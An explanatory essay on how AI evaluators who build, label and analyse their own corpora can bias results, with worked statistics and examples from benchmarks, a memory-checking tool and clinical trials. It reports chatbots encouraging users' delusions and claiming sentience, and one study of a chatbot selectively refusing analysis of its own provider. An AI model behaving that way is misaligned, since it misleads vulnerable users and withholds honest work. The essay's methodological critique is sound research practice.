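# Conflicts of interest and reflexivity when AI evaluators build their own corpus

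## Why people who build a corpus also evaluate with it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system does, such as how often it answers correctly, refuses a request or flatters its user. Nearly every evaluation uses a corpus, which is a collection of material such as test questions, model outputs or transcripts. The people who collect the corpus often also write the labelling rules, label the items and publish the conclusions, and they may have reasons to prefer one conclusion. Bias here mostly means honest error by people who have expectations, which is a separate subject from fraud.

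Researchers have several defences. They can use blind labelling, which means labelling items without knowing the facts that would show which label favours their hypothesis. They can set aside a held-out set of items, which they exclude from all tuning and use only for the final test. They can also freeze a version of the labels before analysis, so that any later change is visible. A timestamp, preferably from a third party, is evidence that a record existed by a certain date. An adversarial pass is a separate review meant to overturn existing labels or findings.

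In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) both built a corpus and decided what to measure in it. They studied long conversations between chatbots and people who come to hold delusional beliefs. Between September 2025 and January 2026 they ran a survey inviting people who felt a chatbot had harmed them to upload their logs, and they received more logs through a non-profit for such users. The corpus consists of logs from 19 people, with 391,562 messages in all. Five members of the team read samples and proposed behaviours to count. Over several rounds of discussion and trial labelling, the team cut 53 candidates to 28. They then had a codebook with definitions, labelling rules, and examples that do and do not fit each definition. One entry covers chatbot messages that claim or imply sentience.

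An annotation is a label that a person or a model attaches to an item in the corpus. The team could not read 391,562 messages against 28 definitions, so they had a large language model (the kind of system that powers chatbots) annotate them by scoring each message from 0 to 10 on each behaviour. For most behaviours, they counted a score of seven or more as a match. To check the model, seven people, all of them authors, labelled 560 messages without seeing its answers, with three people labelling each message. The paper reports that users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages and that chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

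One group of people thus worked as builders, who collect the material and write the codebook, as annotators, who apply it, and as analysts, who draw claims from the labels. A person or team that builds a corpus and also draws conclusions from it is a builder-evaluator. Moore and colleagues are open about this arrangement, and they took extra care where the stakes were highest. Two of them read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and they rejected 12 of the 81 suicidal flags and 51 of the 133 violent ones. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone changed a label to suit a conclusion. The arrangement still carries a risk, and the standard terms for it come from medicine.

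### Conflict of interest

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) complained that doctors and regulators argued about conflicts of interest without having analysed the concept. Thompson defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is usually legitimate and becomes objectionable only when it outweighs the primary one.

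On this account, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it. People accused of a conflict often reply that money would never sway them. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, answers that this misses the point, because the term describes circumstances and implies nothing about motive. Investigating motives would be intrusive and would usually fail, since outsiders cannot see them and decision-makers are not always fully aware of them. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 National Academies chapter that builds on Thompson's work, calls a finding of conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional".

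A better objection is that readers should judge the builder's results and ignore the builder's interests. Thompson replies that most people affected by a professional's decision cannot assess it, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the harm is done. In AI evaluation, this reply is weaker when the builder publishes the corpus and the codebook, because a sceptic can then relabel a sample, but it still holds when the transcripts are too private to release.

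Conflicts also come in degrees. For Thompson, undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship behind it is longer and closer, and the professional has more discretion. Discretion matters especially in corpus work, because deciding whether a chatbot "implies" sentience takes far more judgement than scoring a multiple-choice test. Methodologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices in a study that researchers could have made differently and that would have changed the result.

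A stake is anything that gives an analyst a reason to prefer one conclusion over another. Some stakes are financial, such as a salary from the company whose model is being tested. Others are intellectual, such as a favoured theory, an earlier public claim, or years spent on the corpus. Thompson counts recognition and professional advancement among secondary interests, and explains that rules focus on money because it is easier to measure, without suggesting that it corrupts more. Critics cited in the National Academies' *Conflict of Interest* say this focus draws attention away from career ambition and intellectual bias, though scholars disagree about whether intellectual stakes should count as conflicts.

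The delusion study illustrates an intellectual stake of a kind that most experienced researchers have most of the time. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Moore, which found that chatbots used for therapy-like conversations sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. A positive result, meaning a label or finding that supports the analyst's hypothesis, would therefore also agree with Moore's earlier published finding.

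Some teams take steps to limit the influence of such stakes. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three authors judged samples from a dozen Icelandic benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), marking each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. To stay impartial, they left out two datasets that members of the team had helped create.

### Reflexivity

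Reflexivity means that researchers examine and report how their own position shaped their work. It comes from qualitative social research, where one person may conduct the interviews, choose what to write down and interpret it. According to Bolam, Gleeson and Murphy (2003), in *"Lay Person" or "Health Expert"?*, the practice has arguably gone furthest in ethnography, the close description of a community by someone who spends time in it. Earlier ethnographers kept their subjectivity out of sight. Later writers added "confessional tales", which often described how the project developed. In American sociology, a 1970 book called on sociologists to examine their own assumptions critically.

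Linda Finlay of the Open University describes reflexivity as explicit, self-aware analysis of the researcher's own role. She warns that the process is hard and its value contested, so researchers may back away from it. Researchers now often practise reflexivity as a group. *The Struggle to Belong for Underrepresented Medical Students*, a review of research on medical education, reports that its team met specifically to discuss how their own backgrounds were influencing their reading, at each level of data collection and analysis.

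Reflexivity requires researchers to examine their own thinking, whereas conflict-of-interest rules cover only circumstances that outsiders can see. Moore and colleagues are partly reflexive when they list the professions in their team, which includes a psychiatrist, a professor of psychology and several computer scientists. A fuller account might discuss whether clinical training made the team readier to read an odd message as a symptom.

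### Knowledge and money

Builders label their own material partly because few other people can. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of cooperating AI agents, used seven unpaid annotators, all of them authors. The tasks required specific domain expertise, and the annotators studied the definitions of four behavioural measures and completed pilot labels before they began. The team hid from each reviewer which person or model had written the task.

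Labellers without the right knowledge miss errors that an insider sees at once. Ingimundarson and colleagues found that in the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, the correct answer to one question should have named the country Turkey but named the bird instead. A reviewer who didn't know Icelandic would have missed the error. Thompson similarly accepts that in medicine, letting the discoverer and patent holder of a treatment help design its trial may be the only way to get scientifically valid results.

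Sometimes the builder does the work because the alternatives fail. In *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026), the researchers needed to label how closely students' final code resembled code that an AI had given them. They tried GPT-5, but its labels agreed too little with human labels to be useful, so one author, who had helped develop the codebook, made all the labels.

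Outside experts cost money, while authors' own hours rarely appear in a budget. For *MedFabric* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabrications in medical text, the team recruited three annotators with biomedical training by cold email, explained the task to each on a call and paid them 50 dollars an hour. At that rate, and at a minute per message, it would take about 6,500 hours and cost about 326,000 dollars for one annotator to read the delusion corpus once.

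Familiarity with a corpus has a drawback even for a builder with no stake. When a rule is vague, the person who wrote it fills the gap from memory and may never notice a problem that would make a stranger stop and ask.

### Kappa

When two people label the same items, the obvious check is the share of items on which they agree. That share misleads when one label is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by accident. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

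κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value.

Suppose two readers check 100 transcripts for flattery. Each marks 10 as positive, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance, both would say "yes" with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and both would say "no" with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. It is this low because the readers disagree on 10 transcripts, five in each direction, so only half of the transcripts each reader marked positive were also marked positive by the other.

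This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two sets of labels. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also handles ordered scales. Moore and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of .613 among the author-annotators and a Cohen's kappa of .566 between the language model and the human majority, with raw agreement of 77.9%. The last two figures imply chance agreement of only about 49%, because the team deliberately filled half the check sample with messages the model had flagged. With chance agreement that low, 78% agreement is a better result than 90% in the flattery example.

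There is no fixed kappa threshold for acceptable agreement. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), one author wrote a codebook after reading 20 chat logs, and the team then dropped five entries on which a research assistant and a language model reached a kappa below 0.60. In the delusion study, the model's overall kappa was just below 0.60, and the researchers described it as good agreement.

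Kappa is also unreliable when labels are very lopsided. For that reason, *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of language models that judge other models' outputs, reports raw agreement alongside kappa. A more basic limit is that kappa measures consistency, not correctness. Two authors who wrote a codebook together may agree because the label is right, or because they share a misreading or an expectation.

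### How often authors label their own material

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) did the first large audit of who does the labelling in natural language processing (NLP), the research field behind language technology. They searched titles and abstracts from the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation", and found 1,995 candidate papers. Of these, 1,603 had usable descriptions of human labelling. They counted annotation tasks rather than papers, because one paper may contain several. A task is a set of items that annotators label under the same instructions, and the 1,603 papers contained 2,667 of them.

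Twelve annotators, including co-authors, worked through 72 tasks in 41 other papers by hand. They filled in 26 categories for each task and settled disagreements by discussion or through a third annotator. This cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 a task. The team then tested six language models against the settled answers. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606, compared with 0.585 between pairs of humans. Using it to extract the large dataset cost €8,300, about €3 a task.

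Papers report where the annotators came from for 90.4% of tasks and how many items they labelled for 86.0%. They less often give details that help readers judge whether to trust the labels: 34.1% of tasks come with released guidelines, 24.0% with the annotators' language proficiency and 18.7% with any mention of training. For 1,103 of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 onwards, the papers give no measure of agreement, although some of those tasks had only one annotator and so had no agreement to measure. Kunilovskaya and colleagues treat such gaps as missing information, not as evidence that the researchers skipped the step. Reporting improved over the period, but the improvement slowed after the field introduced a reporting checklist in 2022.

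Tasks in which people judge a model's output are the worst documented. Papers describing them omit recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers that create a dataset for others to use, and this gap persists throughout the period. These omissions matter because a paper's central claim often depends on those judgements.

According to the appendix, authors labelled their own material in 51 of 766 tasks from 2018 to 2021 (6.7%) and in 200 of 1,901 from 2022 to 2025 (10.5%), or 9.4% overall. For another 257 tasks the papers do not identify the annotators, and 69 used mixed groups that may include authors. All these numbers are rough, because the language model reached an alpha of only 0.384 against the settled human answers on the recruitment category, and the keyword search favoured papers that emphasised their annotation.

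Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that author-annotators may be systematically underreported in model evaluation, since papers on it so often omit both recruitment and pay. This is plausible because authors who label their own system's outputs neither recruit nor pay anyone. However, careless reporting about hired annotators would leave the same gaps, and the extracted data do not distinguish between these explanations.

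## How choosing and tuning the material shapes the score

Before anyone labels an item, the builder has decided where to look for material, which items to include, which passages to analyse closely and when to stop collecting. Each decision can favour a conclusion even if every later label is correct. If builders also adjust a tool while looking at the test items, its score on those items can rise much faster than the tool improves.

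### Where the material comes from

Moore and colleagues asked for logs from people who felt harmed, which was a sensible way to learn what delusional conversations look like, but their 15.5% rate of delusional user messages describes only the people in that corpus. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. By its estimates, about 76,000 of every 100 million conversations, or fewer than one in a thousand, have a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The ratio between the two studies' figures means little, because they use different definitions and one counts messages while the other counts conversations. Still, 15.5% would be far too high as a rate for ordinary chatbot use.

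When a behaviour is rare, builders may search for it by keyword. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, reports that hateful posts typically make up between 0.003% and 0.7% of posts on large platforms, so a random sample contains very few. The researchers therefore used 89 hate-related keywords to collect part of their training data, and a third of the tweets in that part were hateful. They acknowledge that a fixed vocabulary limits the kinds of hate speech such a sample can contain. If a builder collected a test set this way and used it to test a detector that looks for similar words, the detector would score well partly because the test set left out hateful posts that don't contain those words.

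### Which items get in

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compared ten widely reused benchmarks with the larger populations their builders drew them from. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe.

An exclusion matters when models compare differently on the missing part. Let *W* be the share of test questions that the builder left out, Δ*ₖ* model A's lead over model B on the kept questions, and Δ*ₓ* its lead on the excluded ones. A's lead on the whole population is then

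Δ = (1 − *W*)Δ*ₖ* + *W*Δ*ₓ*

If the builder excluded 60% of the questions and A leads by 2 points on the rest, A is behind overall whenever it trails by more than about 1.3 points on the excluded questions. Nobody can tell from the benchmark alone whether it does. Li could check for such a reversal only in WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict missing links between word meanings, because the dictionary database behind it is public. When Li put the excluded entries back as possible answers, one of 15 pairs of models changed order, and that reversal disappeared under a different scoring metric.

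Many recent builders make their tests harder by giving candidate questions to a panel of AI models and dropping those that most of the panel answers correctly. When the other models are evenly split, one model's answer can decide whether a question is dropped, and the question stays only if that model gets it wrong. A model's own vote can therefore only lower its score, provided the builder uses the same answers for filtering and scoring. In Li's simulations on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, this effect lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points with a panel of eight and by 0.39 points with a panel of 96. A builder who filters with a competitor's model and then tests their own against it gains an advantage, perhaps without noticing.

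Scam2Prompt is an extreme case among the thirteen corpora of malicious-code requests that *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed. Its builders kept 1,559 innocent-looking prompts that had drawn malicious code from all four models used in construction, so those four models fail on the corpus by design. The builders reported failure rates of 12.7% to 43.8% across an extended panel that added seven newer models, but nobody can tell from the gap whether the newer models are safer.

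Filtering can also favour the models used to do it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical-safety benchmark, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused, which might inflate those families' safety scores. Its authors tested for this effect, and their evidence against it includes scores of 9.06 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.36 for Claude Opus 4.1. That comparison is weak by itself, since the two models may differ in safety for reasons unrelated to the filter.

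Even without a filter, the mix of items can change the overall refusal rate. In RMCBench, another corpus in Young and Moody's review, models refused 28.71% of malicious requests overall, 40.36% of those in ordinary language and 11.52% of those that started from existing code. If nine in ten prompts had been in ordinary language, the same refusal rates for each type would have given an overall rate of about 37%. For this reason, Young and Moody decline to pool refusal rates across corpora and ask builders to publish each corpus's composition.

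### Which passages count as central

Selection can also happen inside a single conversation. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) analyses one 86-turn conversation with a commercial chatbot, which it calls "Model-Z". (RLHF is a method of training models on human feedback.) Lee argues that the chatbot readily analysed other companies but refused comparable questions about its own provider, and calls this selective withholding "learned incapacity".

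Lee held the conversations, chose which sessions to study, removed identifying details and translated the excerpts from Korean. Lee is also the paper's only author, and the paper mentions no second coder or agreement statistic. One selection criterion admitted sessions in which the chatbot refused a type of analysis for sensitive subjects, such as its provider, while the user had asked for the same analysis of other subjects. This pattern is the paper's main finding, so sessions were chosen partly because they showed it. Lee also shaped the conversations through what the paper describes as a "high-pressure interaction strategy", which included pointing out contradictions and demanding that the chatbot explain them.

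Lee labelled all 86 turns as normal performance, refusal or commentary by the chatbot on its own role, and plotted how the labels change over time. The detailed argument rests on 18 turns, which Lee released in English while keeping the full transcript confidential to protect personal data. The examples of normal performance come from turns 14 to 16, which concern start-ups in South Korea, while the refusals that Lee examines begin at turn 40. The examples therefore differ in more than subject, because the first group comes from an early, calm stretch of the conversation and the second from a later one in which the user was pressing the chatbot about itself. Readers can dispute Lee's labels for the 18 turns, but they cannot search the other 68 for a turn where the chatbot criticised its provider or refused a similar question about someone else.

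Lee calls the study exploratory, says that one user and one session give no evidence about prevalence or causes, and asks for replication. The limitations section does not discuss the entry criteria or the lone coder. Lee describes using the three types of label to check each other as a form of "triangulation", but triangulation normally draws on separate sources or observers, and here one person applied all three to one conversation. The study is reasonable evidence that such a pattern can occur, but it offers little basis for saying why.

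### When to stop collecting

A builder who watches the results while collecting questions can stop at a favourable moment. Suppose the builder marks every answer correctly and adds only questions that exactly one of two models, A and B, gets right, with each model equally likely to be the one. After exactly 20 questions, A leads by four or more about 25% of the time. If the builder stops as soon as A leads by four, and otherwise gives up at 20, A ends with that lead about 38% of the time.

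A stopping date helps only if the builder also records exceptions to it. Young and Moody closed their search on 6 May 2026. Four days later, ASTRA's lead author emailed them about the corpus, which contains 1,995 prompts. They applied the same criteria, admitted ASTRA and recorded that it had not come from their search, so a reader can remove it and see what changes. Their main finding, that none of the corpora reports a standard agreement statistic for its refusal labels, is the same with or without ASTRA.

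### Tuning to a visible corpus

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a builder's own test material can mislead. Kwon's tool is for AI systems that store notes, or "memories", from past conversations. Such a system might read "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and store as fact that Alice became an administrator on a particular date. A later step could then grant Alice access based on a rumour. The tool compares each memory with its source and flags it if a hedge, an attribution or another qualification is missing. The basic version uses word lists rather than an AI model.

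Recall is the share of real failures that the tool catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Kwon wrote a set of hedged and attributed phrases that the lists did not contain, then added forty terms to catch them. Recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%. Kwon then wrote a second, similar set and did not look at it while adding terms. Recall on this held-out set was 14%, or two of 14 cases. Kwon searched other people's annotated texts for missing terms in three further rounds, which raised recall to 29%, or four cases. One gain came from "sources say", which the tool had missed because its list had "said" and "says" but not "say". With so few cases, the held-out figure is imprecise, but no plausible error would raise it to 92%.

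Tuning does not always fail this badly. English has fairly few explicit ways to say "not", and when Kwon searched half of a document collection for missing negation terms, recall on the other half rose from 0.88 to 0.94. For attribution, where people can always find another way to say they heard something from someone, recall rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. A score on visible material is most misleading when the behaviour can take many forms the builder has not thought of.

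The test set can also leak into a prompt. FACTWASH has an optional component that asks a language model whether a sentence contains a hedge or an attribution. Kwon wrote an early prompt for it while looking at the tool's failures, and included exact phrases from the held-out set. The model scored 100% with those phrases in the prompt and 93% without them. The leak raised the score far less than the forty added terms did, presumably because a language model recognises most such phrases without help.

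A good score on invented examples may not carry over to real ones. When Kwon let the model flag memories that the word lists had passed, recall on the home-made adversarial corpus reached 93%. On real memories, recall did not change, precision fell by seven points, and all three new flags were wrong.

### Rare failures and low precision

FACTWASH had a precision of 0.73 on the memories that Kwon had used to choose its thresholds, and 0.34 on memories drawn from business email, which Kwon labelled blind. Kwon attributes the drop mostly to how rare the targeted failure is in email. If a share π of items contains the failure, and a tool flags a share *r* of those items and a share *f* of the others, then

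precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

A tool's precision depends on how common failures are in the corpus, even when the tool doesn't change. A tool that flags 90% of failures and 10% of everything else has a precision of 0.90 when half the items are failures, 0.50 when a tenth are, and 0.06 when 0.7% are.

Hate-speech detectors show the same pattern. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Detectors available in 2024 had an average precision (a summary of precision across all alarm thresholds) of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on purpose-written test cases. The rarity of hateful tweets explains only part of the gap. The detectors also often mistook offensive posts for hateful ones, and the academic datasets emphasised different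 target groups from the ones users most often attacked.

For the email test, Kwon took messages from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a failed energy company's correspondence. Kwon selected threads only by whether they contained quoted or forwarded text, because selecting them by hedging words would have favoured the word lists. A language model turned the threads into 1,415 candidate memories, of which FACTWASH flagged 406. Kwon drew 150 flagged and 150 unflagged memories and labelled 101 of the 300 before analysing them, without seeing the tool's verdicts. The protocol description gives no reason for stopping at 101.

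Of the 94 usable memories, Kwon judged 29 to be bad, meaning they would mislead a later reader. Only two of the 29 had lost a hedge or other qualification, and the rest contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. In conversations Kwon had constructed to contain hearsay, lost qualifications accounted for 11 of 20 bad memories. The choice of source thus largely determines whether the tool appears to address a common or a marginal problem.

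The published figures imply that 16 of the 47 flagged email memories were bad, compared with 13 of the 47 unflagged ones. A flag was therefore very weak evidence that an email memory was misleading, and at most two flags can have caught the failure the tool was built to detect. That fits Kwon's explanation, because the basic tool cannot detect inventions. But besides the difference in rarity between the two precision tests, Kwon tuned thresholds on one set and labelled only the other blind, so nobody can say how much of the drop each difference caused.

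Kwon was the only labeller, and checked the labels by relabelling 40 of the items blind and in a new order. The two passes agreed on 28 of the 40 (70%), with a kappa of 0.47. On plain decisions to flag or pass a memory, they agreed on 27 of 35 (77%), with a kappa of 0.55. The second pass was stricter, with six memories moving from acceptable to bad and two the other way. Kwon therefore trusts the direction of the email results but treats their size as uncertain. A bias Kwon held during both passes would also raise the agreement between them.

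### What corpora annotated by strangers revealed

Kwon wrote that the home-made corpus had made the tool look better than it was on four occasions, and turned to texts that other people had annotated for their own purposes. One group of corpora contains 105,596 sentences of biomedical, encyclopedic and news writing, annotated for hedges, negation and attribution. Another corpus, FRANK, contains machine-written news summaries in which people labeled the errors, and Kwon ran the whole tool on 4,800 sentences from it.

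FRANK exposed two defects that none of Kwon's own sets had shown. The tool read cues from neighbouring sentences, so a "not" in one sentence could appear to deny a claim in the next. Its lists also contained some inflected verbs without their base forms, so it blocked a memory that read "german media say" but would have passed one with "says". An author who writes both the lists and the test phrases can easily leave the same gap in each. Fixing the two defects lowered the tool's rate of blocking error-free sentences from 65% to 37.5% and raised its precision on real memories from 68% to 73%.

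The remaining 37.5% is hard to interpret because FRANK's annotators had a different purpose. Most of the errors they marked are invented facts, which FACTWASH's basic checks cannot detect. Dropping "according to the AP" may also be fine in a news summary, but it leaves a memory without its source. The sentence corpora contain no pairs of source and memory and no labels for when a claim held true, so Kwon could not use them to test the tool's check for missing dates.

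Borrowed data can also have unexpected defects. The publishers of one public file of clinical text had replaced every word with an asterisk. Kwon discovered this after the tool's precision on the file was 0.00 across 6,383 sentences, a result that seemed suspiciously clean.

### Remedies before labelling begins

Young and Moody recommend that builders register their inclusion criteria before constructing a corpus, so that readers don't have to infer the criteria from the finished product. This is their judgement about good practice, and their review did not test it. Written criteria show readers how items were chosen, but they can still be biased. Lee's paper states its criteria, for example, and they select for the result. A useful criterion is one that an item can meet whether or not the hypothesis holds.

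Applying the published criteria should also reproduce the corpus. When Li applied the published rule for WN18, the predecessor of WN18RR, the resulting set of entries had an overlap of only 0.149 with the real one, on a scale where 1 means identical. Where models did the filtering, Li asks builders to name the models and keep the models' answers to each item.

Sampling by a rule unrelated to the hypothesis gives the most direct protection, but it requires a lot of annotation when the target is rare. At a prevalence of 0.7%, 20,000 random tweets contain about 140 hateful ones, and Tonneau and colleagues had three annotators label every tweet. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) suggests starting with a random sample and then adding rare cases. Kwon's email design shows how to do this without distorting the estimates. Kwon sampled 37% of the flagged memories but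 only 15% of the unflagged ones, then weighted the results so that each flagged memory stood for about 2.7 in the full pool and each unflagged one for about 6.7. This works because Kwon knew every memory's chance of selection. Weighting can't correct a keyword search in the same way, because posts without the keywords have no chance of being selected.

Held-out sets are strongest when someone else makes them, since an outsider will use phrases the builder would never think of. But the outsider needs to measure the same thing, or the result will be as ambiguous as the 37.5% from FRANK. The set also loses its value as the builder learns from it. Once Kwon had used FRANK to repair the tool, the improved score on FRANK was no longer an independent test. It would be better for an outsider to write new items from the builder's codebook, without seeing the tool or its past failures. FACTWASH has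 not had such a test. Kwon wrote the 14 held-out cases and reports that no outside user has yet run the tool on memories from a system Kwon did not build.

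## How a stake shifts labels, and what blind labelling removes

Even fairly chosen material still has to be labelled. A chatbot message that reads "I am conscious and I suffer" claims sentience under any codebook, and a soup recipe doesn't, so nearly everyone labels such items alike, whatever they hope to find. Labellers' expectations mostly affect ambiguous items, such as a message in which the chatbot writes that it "looks forward" to the next conversation, where two careful people can disagree and both have good reasons.

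*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper about ant research, lists four conditions that make observations prone to bias: a loosely defined variable, a subject that is hard to perceive, a need for subjective assessment, and an observer with an interest at stake. Corpus work often meets all four. The paper also reports that in several psychological studies, two-thirds of simple recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, whereas unbiased errors would split evenly. Bias can therefore affect the labels of clear items too, though it can affect ambiguous ones far more.

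### A gap made from ambiguous items

Suppose a team compares two chatbots for flattery, and the chatbots do not in fact differ. In each group of transcripts, 10% are clearly flattering, 20% are ambiguous and 70% are clearly fine. If *c* is the share of clear positives, *a* the share of ambiguous items and *h* the fraction of ambiguous items that a reader calls positive, then the reader reports a rate of

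*c* + *ah*

An impartial reader calls half the ambiguous items positive and finds 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 20% in both groups. A hopeful reader, who expects the first chatbot to flatter more, calls 70% of the ambiguous items positive in the first group and 40% in the second, and so finds 24% against 18%. The six-point gap comes entirely from the reader, who labelled every clear item correctly and could defend each label on the ambiguous items.

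The usual test for whether a gap could be chance divides it by its standard error, which gives a number called z. With *n* items per group and an overall positive rate *p* of 21%,

z = 0.06 / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 200 items per group, z is about 1.5, and most researchers would call the gap noise. With 1,000 per group, z is about 3.3, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in a thousand tries. Random errors average out as a corpus grows, but the hopeful reader's error stays at six points, so more data makes it look more like a real effect.

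Agreement statistics don't catch this bias. Two impartial readers who settled each ambiguous item independently, with even odds, would agree on all the clear items and half of the ambiguous ones, giving 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.69. Two hopeful readers who both applied the label to 70% of the ambiguous items in one group and 40% in the other would score slightly higher, with 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.73, because they share the same expectation.

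Pairing a hopeful reader with an impartial one doesn't help much if the team looks only at overall agreement, since their kappa is also 0.69. The direction of their disagreements is more informative. In the first group, only the hopeful reader says "yes" on 7% of items, and only the impartial reader does on 3%. In the second group, the figures are 4% and 6%. A team that breaks down its disagreements by group and direction can see the bias, provided that at least one reader doesn't share it.

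### Blind and non-blind assessors of the same patients

Medicine has some of the best measurements of this bias, because some clinical trials had two people assess the same outcome, one who knew which treatment each patient received and one who did not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes were yes-or-no judgements with a subjective element, such as whether a wound had healed.

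They compared odds ratios, here the odds of treatment failure among treated patients divided by the odds among control patients, so a lower number means a more effective treatment. On average, the non-blind odds ratio was 0.64 times the blind one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. If a blind assessor's judgements gave an odds ratio of 0.80, a non-blind assessor's would typically give about 0.51. Results varied a great deal between trials, and the non-blind assessors were more optimistic than the blind ones in 15 of the 21.

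In the 12 trials with data on agreement, blind and non-blind assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the difference between the two kinds of assessor. The whole gap in the flattery example also comes from a net shift of 3% of the items, with 4% moving upwards in one group and 2% downwards in the other.

Non-blind assessors recorded fewer failures than blind assessors in both arms of the trials, 35% fewer among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls. They were more lenient towards both groups, but especially towards treated patients, and only that extra leniency exaggerates the treatment's effect.

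A companion review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covered outcomes on rating scales, such as the severity of an illness. It pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients and found that non-blind assessors shifted the treatment effect by 0.23 standard deviations in the treatment's favour. That made the effect 68% larger, though the confidence interval is wide, from 14% to 230%. Validation studies had reported good agreement between observers for many of the same scales, with a median weighted kappa of 0.64 in the five cases that used this measure.

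In some of these comparisons, the blind assessor worked from photographs while the treating doctor examined the patient, so blinding was not the only difference between them. Each of the 21 trials in the first review had at least one of the possible confounders that the reviewers had listed in advance.

Later reviews give smaller averages. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies of within-trial comparisons, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86. They rated this evidence as moderately certain and described the effects of blinding in general as modest. The exaggeration appears when the outcomes are subjective. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of such comparisons, reports a ratio of 1.01, which means almost no bias, across four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes.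 A label such as "implies sentience" is subjective, so the larger figures are the better guide for corpus work, but they come from doctors judging patients, and the 36% may not hold for transcripts.

Trials that use both blind and non-blind assessors are rarer outside medicine. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, instead matched each blind experiment in evolutionary biology with a similar non-blind one by other researchers. They could extract effect sizes for 83 pairs, and did so without knowing which study in each pair was blind. The non-blind study had the larger effect in 53 pairs, and effects were about 27% larger without blinding. They warn that this is a correlation. Researchers who work blind may be more careful in other ways, and the blind studies tended to have larger samples.

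They then ran an automated search of thousands of life-science papers. Papers without blinding had a higher proportion of statistically significant results, but the exact p-values reported did not differ detectably between the two groups. Only about one paper in seven appeared to use blinding.

### Changing only what the observer believes

A cleaner design shows people the same material twice and changes only what they are told about it. In *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) trained veterinary students to score videos of pigs, cattle and hens. Each student saw every recording twice, once in its original form and once altered slightly to make it hard to recognise. The students received true information about one version and false information about the other, so any systematic difference between the two scores came from the information.

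Students' expectations shifted their scores in all three trials. They saw a higher ratio of friendly to hostile interactions among pigs when they believed the animals had been bred for sociability. They scored cattle as panting more when they thought the day was 5 °C warmer than it was, and they saw more positive emotions in hens from a supposedly organic farm. Born (2024), in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, puts the pig effect at 0.62 standard deviations, with 157 students. That is medium to large by the usual conventions, and the students were trained and had no obvious reward for either answer.

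The effect doesn't always appear. *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings* describes a similar test. People scored the reflexes of fish in duplicated clips, some of which carried false information about how long the fish had been out of water. Raters who expected longer exposure to weaken the reflexes did not score them as weaker when told the exposure was longer.

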